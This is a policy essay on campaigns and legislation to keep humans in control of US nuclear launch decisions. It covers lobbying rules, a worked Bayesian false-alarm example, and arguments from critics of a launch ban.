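In April 2023, Markey and three members of the House, Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have prohibited using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Council for a Livable World endorsed it on 3 May in a statement by its executive director, John Tierney. Tierney, who had served nine terms in the House, urged "my former colleagues on both sides of the aisle" to sign on quickly. He presented the bill as a modest step that would write existing Pentagon policy into law, and noted that the national commission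 on AI had recommended keeping a human in the loop.

The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors on its page for the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, a small share of the House's 435 members. Co-sponsor lists do not record why members joined, so they do not show whether Tierney's appeal persuaded any of them.

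The other well-documented endorsement got its publicity from a commercial film. Kai Bird co-wrote the biography of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that inspired Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer*. He met Markey on 20 July 2023, the day before the film opened in the United States. Markey had by then turned his bill into an amendment to the defence bill. After the meeting, Bird endorsed the amendment, saying that the technology was "too dangerous to gamble with". Markey told Fox News that he wanted to "ensure the robots never have their finger on the nuclear trigger". He used the occasion to ask other senators to vote for the amendment the following week.

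The Future of Life Institute had released *Artificial Escalation* three days before this meeting, but the Fox News report does not mention the film. The national press was already covering *Oppenheimer*, so Markey could connect his amendment to a widely discussed film. Bird is a historian, not an expert on AI or command systems, so his support probably helped the amendment's publicity more than its technical case.

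Groups sometimes make similar statements after Congress has acted. When the defence law for fiscal 2025 included a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons, Encode welcomed it warmly in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The Center for AI Policy was more reserved in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, supporting the law but wanting Congress to do much more the following year.

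### Pressure during the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Three AI policy groups wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees on 3 June 2026, a week before the Senate committee finished its draft (ARI, 2026). The groups were Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network.

The groups wanted the bill to require that a person approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This requirement is close to meaningful human control, but the letter is about lethal weapons in general and makes no specific request about nuclear launch. To show that the idea was not partisan, the signatories quoted Vice President J.D. Vance, who had said in a speech at the Air Force Academy a few days earlier that humans must make decisions over life and death.

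Like Human Rights Watch, the groups also objected that the Pentagon's directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate committee kept the phrase in its draft but, as Liang explains, added some detail, such as requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The groups therefore got part of what they wanted, but probably not because of the letter. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the bill behind this text only five days after the letter and had presumably been working on it for some time.

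In July, Liang reported in the Arms Control Association's magazine what the Senate committee had accepted and left out. Several other Democrats, including Slotkin and Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly, had recently introduced proposals on military AI, so supporters of stronger rules could cite other texts.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, presented the argument to a gathering of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo in Italy on 14 July. In his remarks, which the association published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warned that AI in nuclear operations would probably increase the risk of miscalculation. He quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who had said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. A speech in Italy can reach Congress only indirectly, through the press or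 an aide who reads the published text.

On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. It called for "robust guardrails" on military AI in the final bill and, like the June letter, addressed military AI as a whole. This broader debate may help a ban on AI launch decisions, because legislators can include it in a larger package of rules, but it could also make the ban easier to overlook.

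### Lobbying limits and disclosures

The Future of Life Institute and the Federation of American Scientists are charities under US tax law. Charities can lobby, but the IRS, the federal tax agency, may remove a charity's tax exemption if lobbying becomes a "substantial part" of its activities. The agency judges this case by case and considers the time that staff and volunteers spend on lobbying as well as the money.

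Because this standard is vague, a charity can choose a fixed spending limit instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale that starts at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes. A charity that spends $5 million a year, for example, can use up to $400,000 of it for lobbying. No charity that chooses this option can spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying, according to The Conversation's *Charities are allowed to do some lobbying*.

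The spending limit is lower for campaigns that work through the public. According to the Alliance for Justice's *How to Measure Your Lobbying Limits* (2021), direct lobbying means telling legislators or their staff to support or oppose legislation, while grassroots lobbying means urging the public to contact legislators about it. A charity can spend at most a quarter of its total lobbying limit on grassroots lobbying, so the charity in the example could spend up to $100,000 on a public appeal for a particular bill.

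By these definitions, a film about the dangers of AI or a paper that reviews policy options is generally not lobbying unless it urges support for specific legislation. A charity can make a general request like the one that came with *Artificial Escalation* without using its lobbying allowance. If the institute had asked viewers to write to Congress in support of Markey's bill, some of the cost might have counted as grassroots lobbying. There is no direct evidence that this is why the request was so general, but the rules give charities a reason to prefer education to specific demands.

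Council for a Livable World endorses candidates for office, which charities may not do. It also belongs to a class of nonprofit that can lobby without a spending limit if the lobbying serves the organization's purpose. Tierney could therefore ask his former colleagues to support a bill without the expense counting toward a cap.

Organisations that hire lobbyists must also file regular public reports. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* page lists lobbying filings totalling about $450,000 through March 2026 and names the law firm Dentons as the institute's lobbyist. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* gives the subject of one engagement as "artificial intelligence policy issues". The bills it lists for an earlier engagement are mostly government spending bills for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and the list includes nothing on nuclear launch. The institute's lobbyists may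 have raised nuclear launch as part of AI policy, but these records do not show it.

Other filings are more specific. The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) reported lobbying on the previous year's defence bill, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, later signed the June letter to the committees. A July *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act along with the House and Senate defence bills. It names seven lobbyists, including two former members of Congress. It also mentions "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", so the client was evidently interested in much more than nuclear weapons. The report does not record what the lobbyists asked for, or whether anyone in Congress agreed.

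Companies spend far more on lobbying than these groups do. According to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, lobbyists reported representing 774 organisations on AI in 2025. AI governance groups typically spent a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less. Lockheed Martin spent $15.7 million and Microsoft $10.1 million on lobbying across all issues, not just AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 individual lobbyists who worked on AI issues that year. These figures don't show that companies opposed a ban on AI launch decisions, but they do show how many other people were competing for the attention of the same legislators and staff.

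### Other parliaments

Campaigners seem to have done much less work on nuclear command with parliaments outside the United States. The 2025 framework, for example, contains requests for heads of government to act but no particular role for their legislatures.

Parliaments have discussed AI in nuclear command mainly as part of the debate on autonomous weapons. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems recommended that the British government lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons and AI in March 2024. Neither the recommendation nor the resolution was binding on any government.

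## The case for a legal ban on AI launch decisions

Campaigners argue that AI systems make mistakes, that people in a hurry often fail to catch them, and that a mistaken nuclear launch is permanent. They conclude that Congress should make it illegal for a machine to decide on one. No single document contains the whole argument. Its steps come from papers by the Future of Life Institute and from statements by the sponsors of the 2023 bill on AI and nuclear launch. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

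1. AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict, and nobody has data from a modern nuclear war to train or test them on. Chaudhry and Klein point out that the only two nuclear attacks in history took place in very different conditions from today's.
2. Automation leaves people less time for judgement. Missiles arrive in minutes, so Chaudhry and Klein doubt that anyone could independently verify what an AI system reported.
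3. People who are short of time defer to machines. If a system reported an enemy launch, Chaudhry and Klein argue, operators would be unlikely to challenge it whether or not it was right.
4. Rivalry pushes countries to adopt systems before testing them properly. The Future of Life Institute makes this point in its 2023 primer, and adds that the same pressure can encourage automation bias.
5. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch. Chaudhry and Klein want special caution with AI in any military decision that has "major, irreversible consequences".
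6. Human control rests on policies that an administration can change. Senator Markey's office described the 2023 bill as protection against "any future change in policy", in a press release that Framingham Source published.

Therefore, Congress should prohibit AI from making the launch decision.

The first five premises are reasons to worry about AI almost anywhere in nuclear command, and only the sixth is a reason for the remedy to be a law.

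### Errors, speed and deference

The claim about missing data is true of nuclear war but too broad for warning sensors. Satellites and radars have observed thousands of real missile tests and space launches, and Agahi describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Engineers can therefore test detection software on real events. They cannot do the same for software that judges whether a launch is the start of a war or predicts how an enemy will respond to a counterattack, and a machine with authority to launch would have to do both. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group warn that such software might produce "unpredictable and unexplainable results", rather than stop working, when faced with a situation unlike its training.

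Whether automation shortens the time for judgement depends on what people do with the time it saves. Suppose a president has eight minutes to decide, and analysts need five of them to combine sensor data and prepare a briefing. If software does this in one minute, the president gains four. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group concede that AI could help in this way, but explain why the benefit may not last. A country with faster analysis than its rival has more time to decide well, but if both countries optimise for speed, neither has an advantage and both may have to leave more decisions to machines.

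Some evidence from conventional war suggests that people use faster analysis to act sooner. According to Agahi, US forces used AI to identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly reduced targeting time. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September. However, commanders in a conventional air campaign can usually slow down, unlike a president facing incoming missiles, so these cases are better evidence of poor checking than of how much time would be available in a nuclear crisis.

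Chaudhry and Klein refer to "studies" on deference to machines, but they cite a BBC News article about trust in machines in other fields. Firmer research exists on automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines, but this tendency varies. People also ignore machines that have often been wrong, and the institute's primer lists "under-trust" of AI among the problems that need research. Nuclear warning crews train for false alarms, which probably makes them more sceptical than the average computer user. The prediction that operators would accept any warning is therefore too strong.

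### A worked example of a false alarm

The value of a human check depends mostly on whether the person can reach a conclusion independently of the machine. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. The figures are not estimates of how any real system performs, which governments keep secret. Assume that:

- **Prior probability:** on any given day, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000.
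- **Detection rate:** if there is an attack, the warning system raises an alarm 99 per cent of the time.
- **False-alarm rate:** on a day without an attack, the chance of an alarm is 1 in 1,000. That is about one false alarm every three years.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack given alarm) = (detection rate × prior) ÷ [(detection rate × prior) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))]

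= (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ [(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.001 × 0.99999)] ≈ 0.0098

About 99 per cent of alarms are therefore false. Over 10 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. False alarms greatly outnumber real ones, even though the system is very accurate, because attacks are so rare.

Now suppose an officer must confirm each alarm, and correctly confirms 95 per cent of real attacks. Assume that an independent officer, who looks at data from a separate sensor without seeing the machine's conclusion, wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms, and that a dependent officer, who sees only the machine's output and usually trusts it, wrongly confirms 90 per cent of false alarms.

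| Who has confirmed the alarm | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 99 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Machine and dependent officer | 94 | 9,000 | 99% |
| Machine and independent officer | 94 | 500 | 84% |
| Machine and two independent officers | 89 | 25 | 22% |

The dependent officer has the same legal power to say no as the independent officer, but the dependent officer's confirmation barely changes the odds that an attack is real. A confirmation multiplies those odds by the rate at which the officer confirms real attacks, divided by the rate at which the officer confirms false alarms. For the independent officer this is 95 ÷ 5, or 19. For the dependent officer it is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06.

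In the example, each independent check also causes the country to miss 5 per cent of the real attacks it would otherwise have recognised.

Better software would help too, but on these numbers a tenfold improvement is worth less than an independent check. If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, an alarm that an independent officer had confirmed would be false about 35 per cent of the time. With a dependent officer, the figure would be about 91 per cent, which is worse than the 84 per cent for the original machine with an independent officer.

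The United States already checks for agreement between radar and infrared satellites, which provides some of this independence. AI could unintentionally weaken it if one program merges both kinds of data into a single score before a person sees either, because a fault in that program would affect both. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group therefore want a separate source of information wherever probabilistic AI helps to detect threats. They also suggest backup algorithms with different training data, although two programs that learned from similar simulations could still fail in the same situation.

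The result also depends heavily on the prior probability of an attack, which might be 1 in 1,000 per day in a severe crisis. At that rate, an alarm from the machine alone would be false about half the time. Confirmation by an independent officer would cut this to 5 per cent, while confirmation by a dependent one would leave it at 49 per cent. An independent check is therefore even more valuable in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to act on its result.

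Software can easily get the prior wrong. Suppose engineers train it on simulations in which half the cases are attacks, and never adjust for how rare attacks are. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the software would report a 99.9 per cent chance of attack, although the same alarm is 99 per cent likely to be false at the original prior. The engineers could correct this only if they knew how likely an attack was on that day, which depends on politics as much as on sensors.

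### Irreversible errors

Even after two independent checks, 22 per cent of the alarms in the example are false. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a president who launched on such an alarm would run the same risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A president who waited might lose many land-based missiles if the attack was real, but could probably still retaliate from submarines. Waiting by mistake is therefore usually easier to recover from than launching by mistake.

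This reasoning is an argument against launching quickly on any warning and has little to do with AI, because a president can also launch by mistake after reading a faulty radar report. It still supports a ban because a person can hesitate. An automatic system would launch as soon as the data met its conditions, even if somebody in the command centre had doubts. A law that requires a human decision at least preserves the option of waiting.

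### Rivalry and verification

Recent American policy gives some support to the claim that rivalry leads to hasty adoption. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee, in its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems are reliable, but the latest Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

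The pressure to automate the launch decision itself is probably weaker. A country gains from launching faster only if it would otherwise lose its weapons, and the United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines, where they are hard to destroy. China has more reason to worry because it relies heavily on mobile land-based launchers. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group warn that AI surveillance could make these launchers easier to find, and that a country that feared losing them might use nuclear weapons earlier in a crisis. An American ban on machine launch would not limit AI surveillance, so China would still have one of its strongest reasons to automate.

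Opponents can also object that rivals may not accept the same rule, and that nobody could check whether they followed it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether software can launch them. The two organisations list mistrust, secrecy and the fear of losing a strategic edge among the other obstacles to an agreement.

The institute's primer quotes a response from the National Security Commission on AI. The commission agreed that nobody could verify joint promises to keep humans in charge, but thought such promises "could still be stabilizing" because countries would have less incentive to build risky command systems if they were confident that others were not building them. The commission called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. In a prisoner's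 dilemma, each side does better by building the system whatever the other side does, so an unverifiable promise should change nothing.

Automatic launch is probably closer to an assurance game, because a system that can start a war by mistake also endangers the country that owns it. Decision support is harder to classify, because a country might well want faster and better intelligence even if its rival had promised to do without it. The verification objection is also much more serious for a broad rule that covers decision-support software.

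A ban on machine launch could make sense even without a promise from China or Russia, because a false alarm in an American system would endanger Americans whatever rules those countries followed. Chaudhry and Klein add that limits on AI would send a useful signal to adversaries. A public law is probably a more believable signal than an internal policy, since Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

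Governments have made some progress on promising human control, but not on verifying those promises. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Markey and Representative Ted Lieu asked President Trump to get a commitment from Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a person must take part in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,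 2026).

### The objection that the rule already exists

American policy already requires a person to decide on a nuclear launch, so a law might seem redundant. The sponsors of the 2023 bill cited the Biden administration's human-in-the-loop policy in the bill itself (Common Dreams, 2023). Congress has since adopted a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the fiscal 2025 defence law. In their September letter, Lieu and Markey wrote that the United States "already requires" AI not to compromise the principle of keeping a human in the loop. Using this requirement as a model for China makes it difficult to argue that American law leaves a dangerous gap.

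The best argument for a ban is that the existing rules are easy to weaken, because each administration can write its own nuclear policy. Trump's order to update the directive on autonomous weapons shows how quickly an administration can reopen such rules, although that directive does not cover most of nuclear command. The statement in the fiscal 2025 law is harder to remove, but it only states a principle and does not cut off funding for a system that violates it. Lieu said that a binding law would keep a human in control "no matter what happens in the future".

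Members of Congress have made similar arguments about conventional weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July bill that would put human oversight into federal law, even though the Pentagon already has a policy on it.

There is no public evidence that any recent administration has wanted a machine to make the launch decision. A ban would therefore protect against an unlikely change of policy. The burden would be small, since the military would not have to give up anything it is known to be planning, and the possible loss is enormous. But for the same reason, the ban would change very little immediately. A future Congress could also repeal it.

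### The objection from presidential authority

The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, though a president might argue that Congress cannot regulate the launch decision because the president is commander in chief. The 2023 bill relied on control of spending, which Congress has used to limit nuclear policy before. For example, several recent defence laws have barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce its deployed intercontinental missiles below 400.

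The objection is most plausible for automatic retaliation. A president might want a machine to strike back if an attack killed everyone with authority to give the order. A ban would remove that option, and government lawyers could argue that Congress may not tell a commander in chief how to pass on orders in wartime. No court has decided this question. In the 1952 Supreme Court case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. That helps supporters of a ban, but Jackson did not say that Congress always prevails.

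A ban on machine launch would leave the president free to decide whether to launch, and would only stop him from giving that decision to a machine. It would restrict the president much less than another proposal by Markey and Lieu, which would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war.

Enforcement is a practical problem, because no judge could intervene in the few minutes before a launch. The ban would have to work earlier, while officials were deciding what to design and buy. Officials who spend money that Congress has barred them from spending can face discipline or even prosecution, so they have good reason to ask a lawyer first. An automatic launch system would probably take years to build and need many such officials to cooperate. A ban is therefore more likely to stop a planned system than an order improvised during a war.

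### What a ban would cover

The premises about errors, time and deference apply to the whole chain of nuclear command, but a ban on AI launch decisions covers only the last decision in that chain. The table below compares this ban with a broader rule that also covers decision support.

| Premise | Ban on machine launch | Broader rule covering decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable errors | An error could no longer cause a launch by itself, but could still mislead the president | Could require testing or exclude unreliable uses |
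| Less time for judgement | Little effect | Could limit uses that speed up a crisis, but could not slow down a missile |
| Deference to machines | A person must decide, but may still defer | Could require training and independent information |
| Rivalry | Would keep one kind of system out of the US arsenal | Could delay many systems, at a higher cost if rivals went ahead |
| Irreversible errors | A person could choose to wait | Same, with a better chance of spotting a false alarm |
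| Changeable policy | Congress would have to vote to allow machine launch | Same for more systems, but much harder to draft |

Chaudhry and Klein write that involving humans only at the "tail-end" of the decision is unlikely to prevent escalation, and they want meaningful human control at every step. The sponsors of the 2023 bill mostly talked about launch, although their text also covered target selection.

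Senator Gillibrand's bill from June 2026, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is somewhat broader and would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets as well as from carrying out a launch. Other high-risk military AI could still analyse and recommend, but a senior official would have to approve it before operational use. For each approved use, the Pentagon would have to name an accountable person with enough training to understand the system's weaknesses and a "practical ability" to override it. That person would also need access to the information behind significant recommendations, but only "to the extent technically feasible". This exception could matter a great deal for an AI system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct.

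The bill does not guarantee a minimum time to decide on a launch, and it is hard to see how a law on AI could. Even if the warning system contained no AI, a president who wanted to respond before enemy warheads landed would have only minutes to decide. The surest way to gain more time is through nuclear strategy, by being willing to wait until after the warheads land.

The campaigners' premises therefore support a ban on machine launch, which some critics consider too narrow, but they also support further measures. If a machine can launch by itself, nobody has a chance to catch its mistake. Even a deferential officer catches a few, and in the example the officer stops 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. To catch most of the rest, the officer would need independent information, which the ban does not require anyone to provide.

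## Critics of the films and critics of the ban

Some critics think the campaign's films frighten people about unlikely events. Others accept that the danger is real but think a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would barely reduce it. A smaller group of deterrence specialists wants more automation in nuclear command, and two of them have proposed a system that could retaliate by itself.

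### Scharre's objections to *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre probably wrote the most detailed criticism of any of the films. A former Army Ranger, he had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, he complained that the film's "slick production quality" hid leaps of logic. He did not dispute that engineers could build the drones. But he argued that the plot depends on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

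- governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction
- nobody will have an effective defence against them
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied a month later.

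*Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Russell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) said that factories were already mass-producing one such weapon, the Switchblade, a drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan and an anti-personnel warhead. In 2016 the US Air Force had also released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, which flew as a coordinated swarm. But the Switchblade still needed a radio link to an operator, and the Perdix drones were unarmed. The examples show that the US military wanted small lethal drones and swarms, but not that any government wanted to use them for mass killing.

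Russell and his co-authors expected production to rise steeply once one operator could send out thousands of drones. The war in Ukraine has since led to the mass production of small attack drones, but each one usually has its own pilot. Choussat (2026) explains that software still cannot reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, and that it would be easier to design drones for indiscriminate killing. Russell similarly estimated, speaking to Crowder in 2017, that a slaughterbot would be good enough if it worked half the time. The technical obstacles are therefore greater for an army that wants to spare its own troops than for a terrorist who does not care whom the drones kill.

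Scharre listed ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and said that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. Russell and his co-authors replied with the example of the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that Britain had every reason to find a defence, but that after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective. The comparison is only partly fair, because British fighters had already forced Germany to switch to night bombing by shooting down too many of its aircraft by day.

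Chicken wire could protect a building whose owners expected an attack, but not students walking across a campus. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost drones, agreed with the film on this point and wanted the US government to fund research on defences before it needed them. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, governments could hang nets everywhere if such drones became common, but attackers could adapt, such as by using chemical weapons.

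The two sides disagreed most about terrorism. Scharre thought terrorists could easily turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nobody could prevent this. But he did not think they could get enough advanced drones for a massacre on the scale shown in the film. Russell and his co-authors expected mass-produced drones to cost less than an AK-47 rifle, and noted that ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015. At $1,000 per drone, ISIS could have bought two million only by spending that entire budget on them and finding a seller.

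In his final contribution to *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre pointed to a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger attacks with more autonomous drones, but not on a scale that would make them weapons of mass destruction.

### Whether a ban on autonomous weapons would work

Scharre argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building their own weapons. He also doubted that it would cover the drones in the film, because they target particular people rather than killing indiscriminately. Russell and his co-authors replied that history contradicts the claim that a ban would fail.

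Steve Wright, a politics lecturer at Leeds Beckett University who belonged to a group campaigning against armed robots, wrote in *The Conversation* that the landmine treaty had roughly halved the estimated number of casualties, even though some countries had not joined. He admitted that a ban on autonomous weapons would not stop every terrorist, but said it would limit the stockpiles that terrorists could buy or steal from.

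Scharre later saw some merit in the landmine comparison. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he explained that armies could use landmines legally if they marked the minefields, but many scattered mines from the air. Campaigners concluded that governments would not use the weapon responsibly and had to give it up. Scharre called the same argument about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible", though he did not adopt it. He also described the opposing view that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, so a new treaty would only prohibit what is already illegal.

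By the end of the exchange, the two sides mostly agreed about what engineers could build. Scharre wrote that the remaining disagreements had as much to do with politics and institutions as with science. Politics and institutions also matter in *Artificial Escalation*, since the story depends on what officers do with the software's advice. Scharre seems to take the film's main mechanism seriously. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared stock-market flash crashes to a possible "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control.

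### The charge that frightening fiction distorts priorities

Peter Lee, who taught politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, objected to both the method and the plot of *Slaughterbots*. Writing alongside Wright, he compared the film to H.G. Wells's science fiction, which created panic in the early twentieth century. He thought that few armies and no terrorists could afford single-shot drones on a mass scale, and that killers have much cheaper weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered 850,000 people in three months, mostly with machetes and garden tools. Lee wanted "calm discussion and serious debate" about how to use new technology well.

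Wright replied that viewers should take the film more as a "wake-up call" than as a realistic portrayal. He conceded that most political violence would be carried out with ordinary small arms for some time. This is a weaker defence than Russell's, because a film can alarm people without helping them judge which danger to address first.

Peter W. Singer, a political scientist known for his books on military technology, makes a similar complaint in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He argues that dramatic stories have led researchers, funders and officials to focus on the fear that AI will launch nuclear weapons, when other risks are more likely. He names the Future of Life Institute and the US Departments of Defense and Energy among the funders of research on this fear.

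Singer gives several reasons why governments will not hand over the launch decision to AI. Enemies could manipulate the data an AI system receives, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Existing American law and the 2024 agreement with China are also obstacles.

His main reason is political. He writes that leaders have great confidence in their own judgement and would not let AI choose even a Supreme Court justice. An elected president who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would probably lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

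Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear command. AI helps them find moving targets and check whether they have hit them, as in the 2026 war against Iran, when US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. But nuclear targets are usually large and mostly chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence, although China would be unlikely to publish its most secret nuclear projects.

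This argument does not apply to much of *Artificial Escalation*, because human leaders make every decision to launch in that film. It applies more directly to the film's assumption that governments would connect AI for conventional war to nuclear command, and to the officers' habit of accepting what the software recommends. Singer writes that political leaders would never blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, but the officers in the film are not political leaders and have hardly any time to form their own judgement.

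Singer's view of the film's 24 seconds of automated reactions is close to the campaigners' view. He expects rival military AI systems to interact for the first time in a real confrontation, where miscalculation is "almost certain". He also worries about false information, an arms race in AI, and hypersonic missiles that can manoeuvre to avoid detection and leave leaders only minutes to respond. He prefers limits on those missiles, better defences and more education for leaders to "purely symbolic measures" on AI and nuclear weapons.

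The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample to Singer's political argument. In the 1980s it built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. If it found both, three officers in a deep bunker were to send up rockets that would order the remaining missiles to launch. People still had to act, but Soviet leaders had agreed in advance to let sensors help decide when.

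Singer also counts existing law among the obstacles to machines launching nuclear weapons, which seems inconsistent with calling such measures purely symbolic. He would probably reply that laws can change, but leaders will still want to keep control. On priorities, he shows that many institutions have funded research on AI and nuclear war, but he doesn't show that they would otherwise have spent the money on hypersonic missile work. In Congress, a ban may compete only mildly with other priorities, because it takes up very little of a defence bill that covers hundreds of other subjects.

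### The argument that a launch ban is too narrow

Other critics think the danger comes before the launch decision. A person can order a strike because of flawed machine analysis, and a rule that requires a human decision would not prevent this. The rule might do harm if it led legislators to think they had solved the problem.

Peter Rautenbach of the Canadian Pugwash Group, which works on nuclear disarmament, made this objection in the title of a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe* (2023). He does not oppose all AI in nuclear command. His earlier article *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) said AI could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous, but warned that its limitations could also make nuclear use more likely "subtly and without warning".

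The false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows what a human check can and cannot do. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a malfunction. Scharre and Depp (2024), in War on the Rocks, explain that he found the number of missiles suspiciously low and that ground radars had not picked them up. Besides being in the loop, Petrov had a second source of information and some idea of what a real attack would look like, both of which an officer who saw only a single combined score would lack.

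People do not always look for such information, even when they intend to. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards wrongly remembered that there had been other evidence. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that "the Petrov of the future" might not use his judgement, or might not be there at all.

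Some campaigners agree that a launch ban is too narrow. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued in November 2023 that a final human decision would not be enough. She quoted the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that people are "very poor" at monitoring automated systems and stepping in when necessary. Sundeep Waslekar runs the Strategic Foresight Group, which worked with the Future of Life Institute on the 2025 framework. In *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* (Waslekar, 2025), he accepts that none of the five major nuclear powers says it uses AI to launch weapons. He calls this "true but misleading", because they use AI to detect threats and select targets.

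The phrase "human in the loop" is part of the problem. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), it has historically meant that a person verifies and analyses what the command system reports. A legislator who votes for a human in the loop may therefore have this older, more demanding practice in mind, although the legal text requires only that a person approve a launch.

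AI outside the launch decision can also make war more likely. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider three areas of risk: nuclear command, a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI. A launch ban applies only to part of the first. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives an example of the second in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He warns that if an adversary could use AI to find missile submarines reliably, a country might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate.

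### What these critics would require instead

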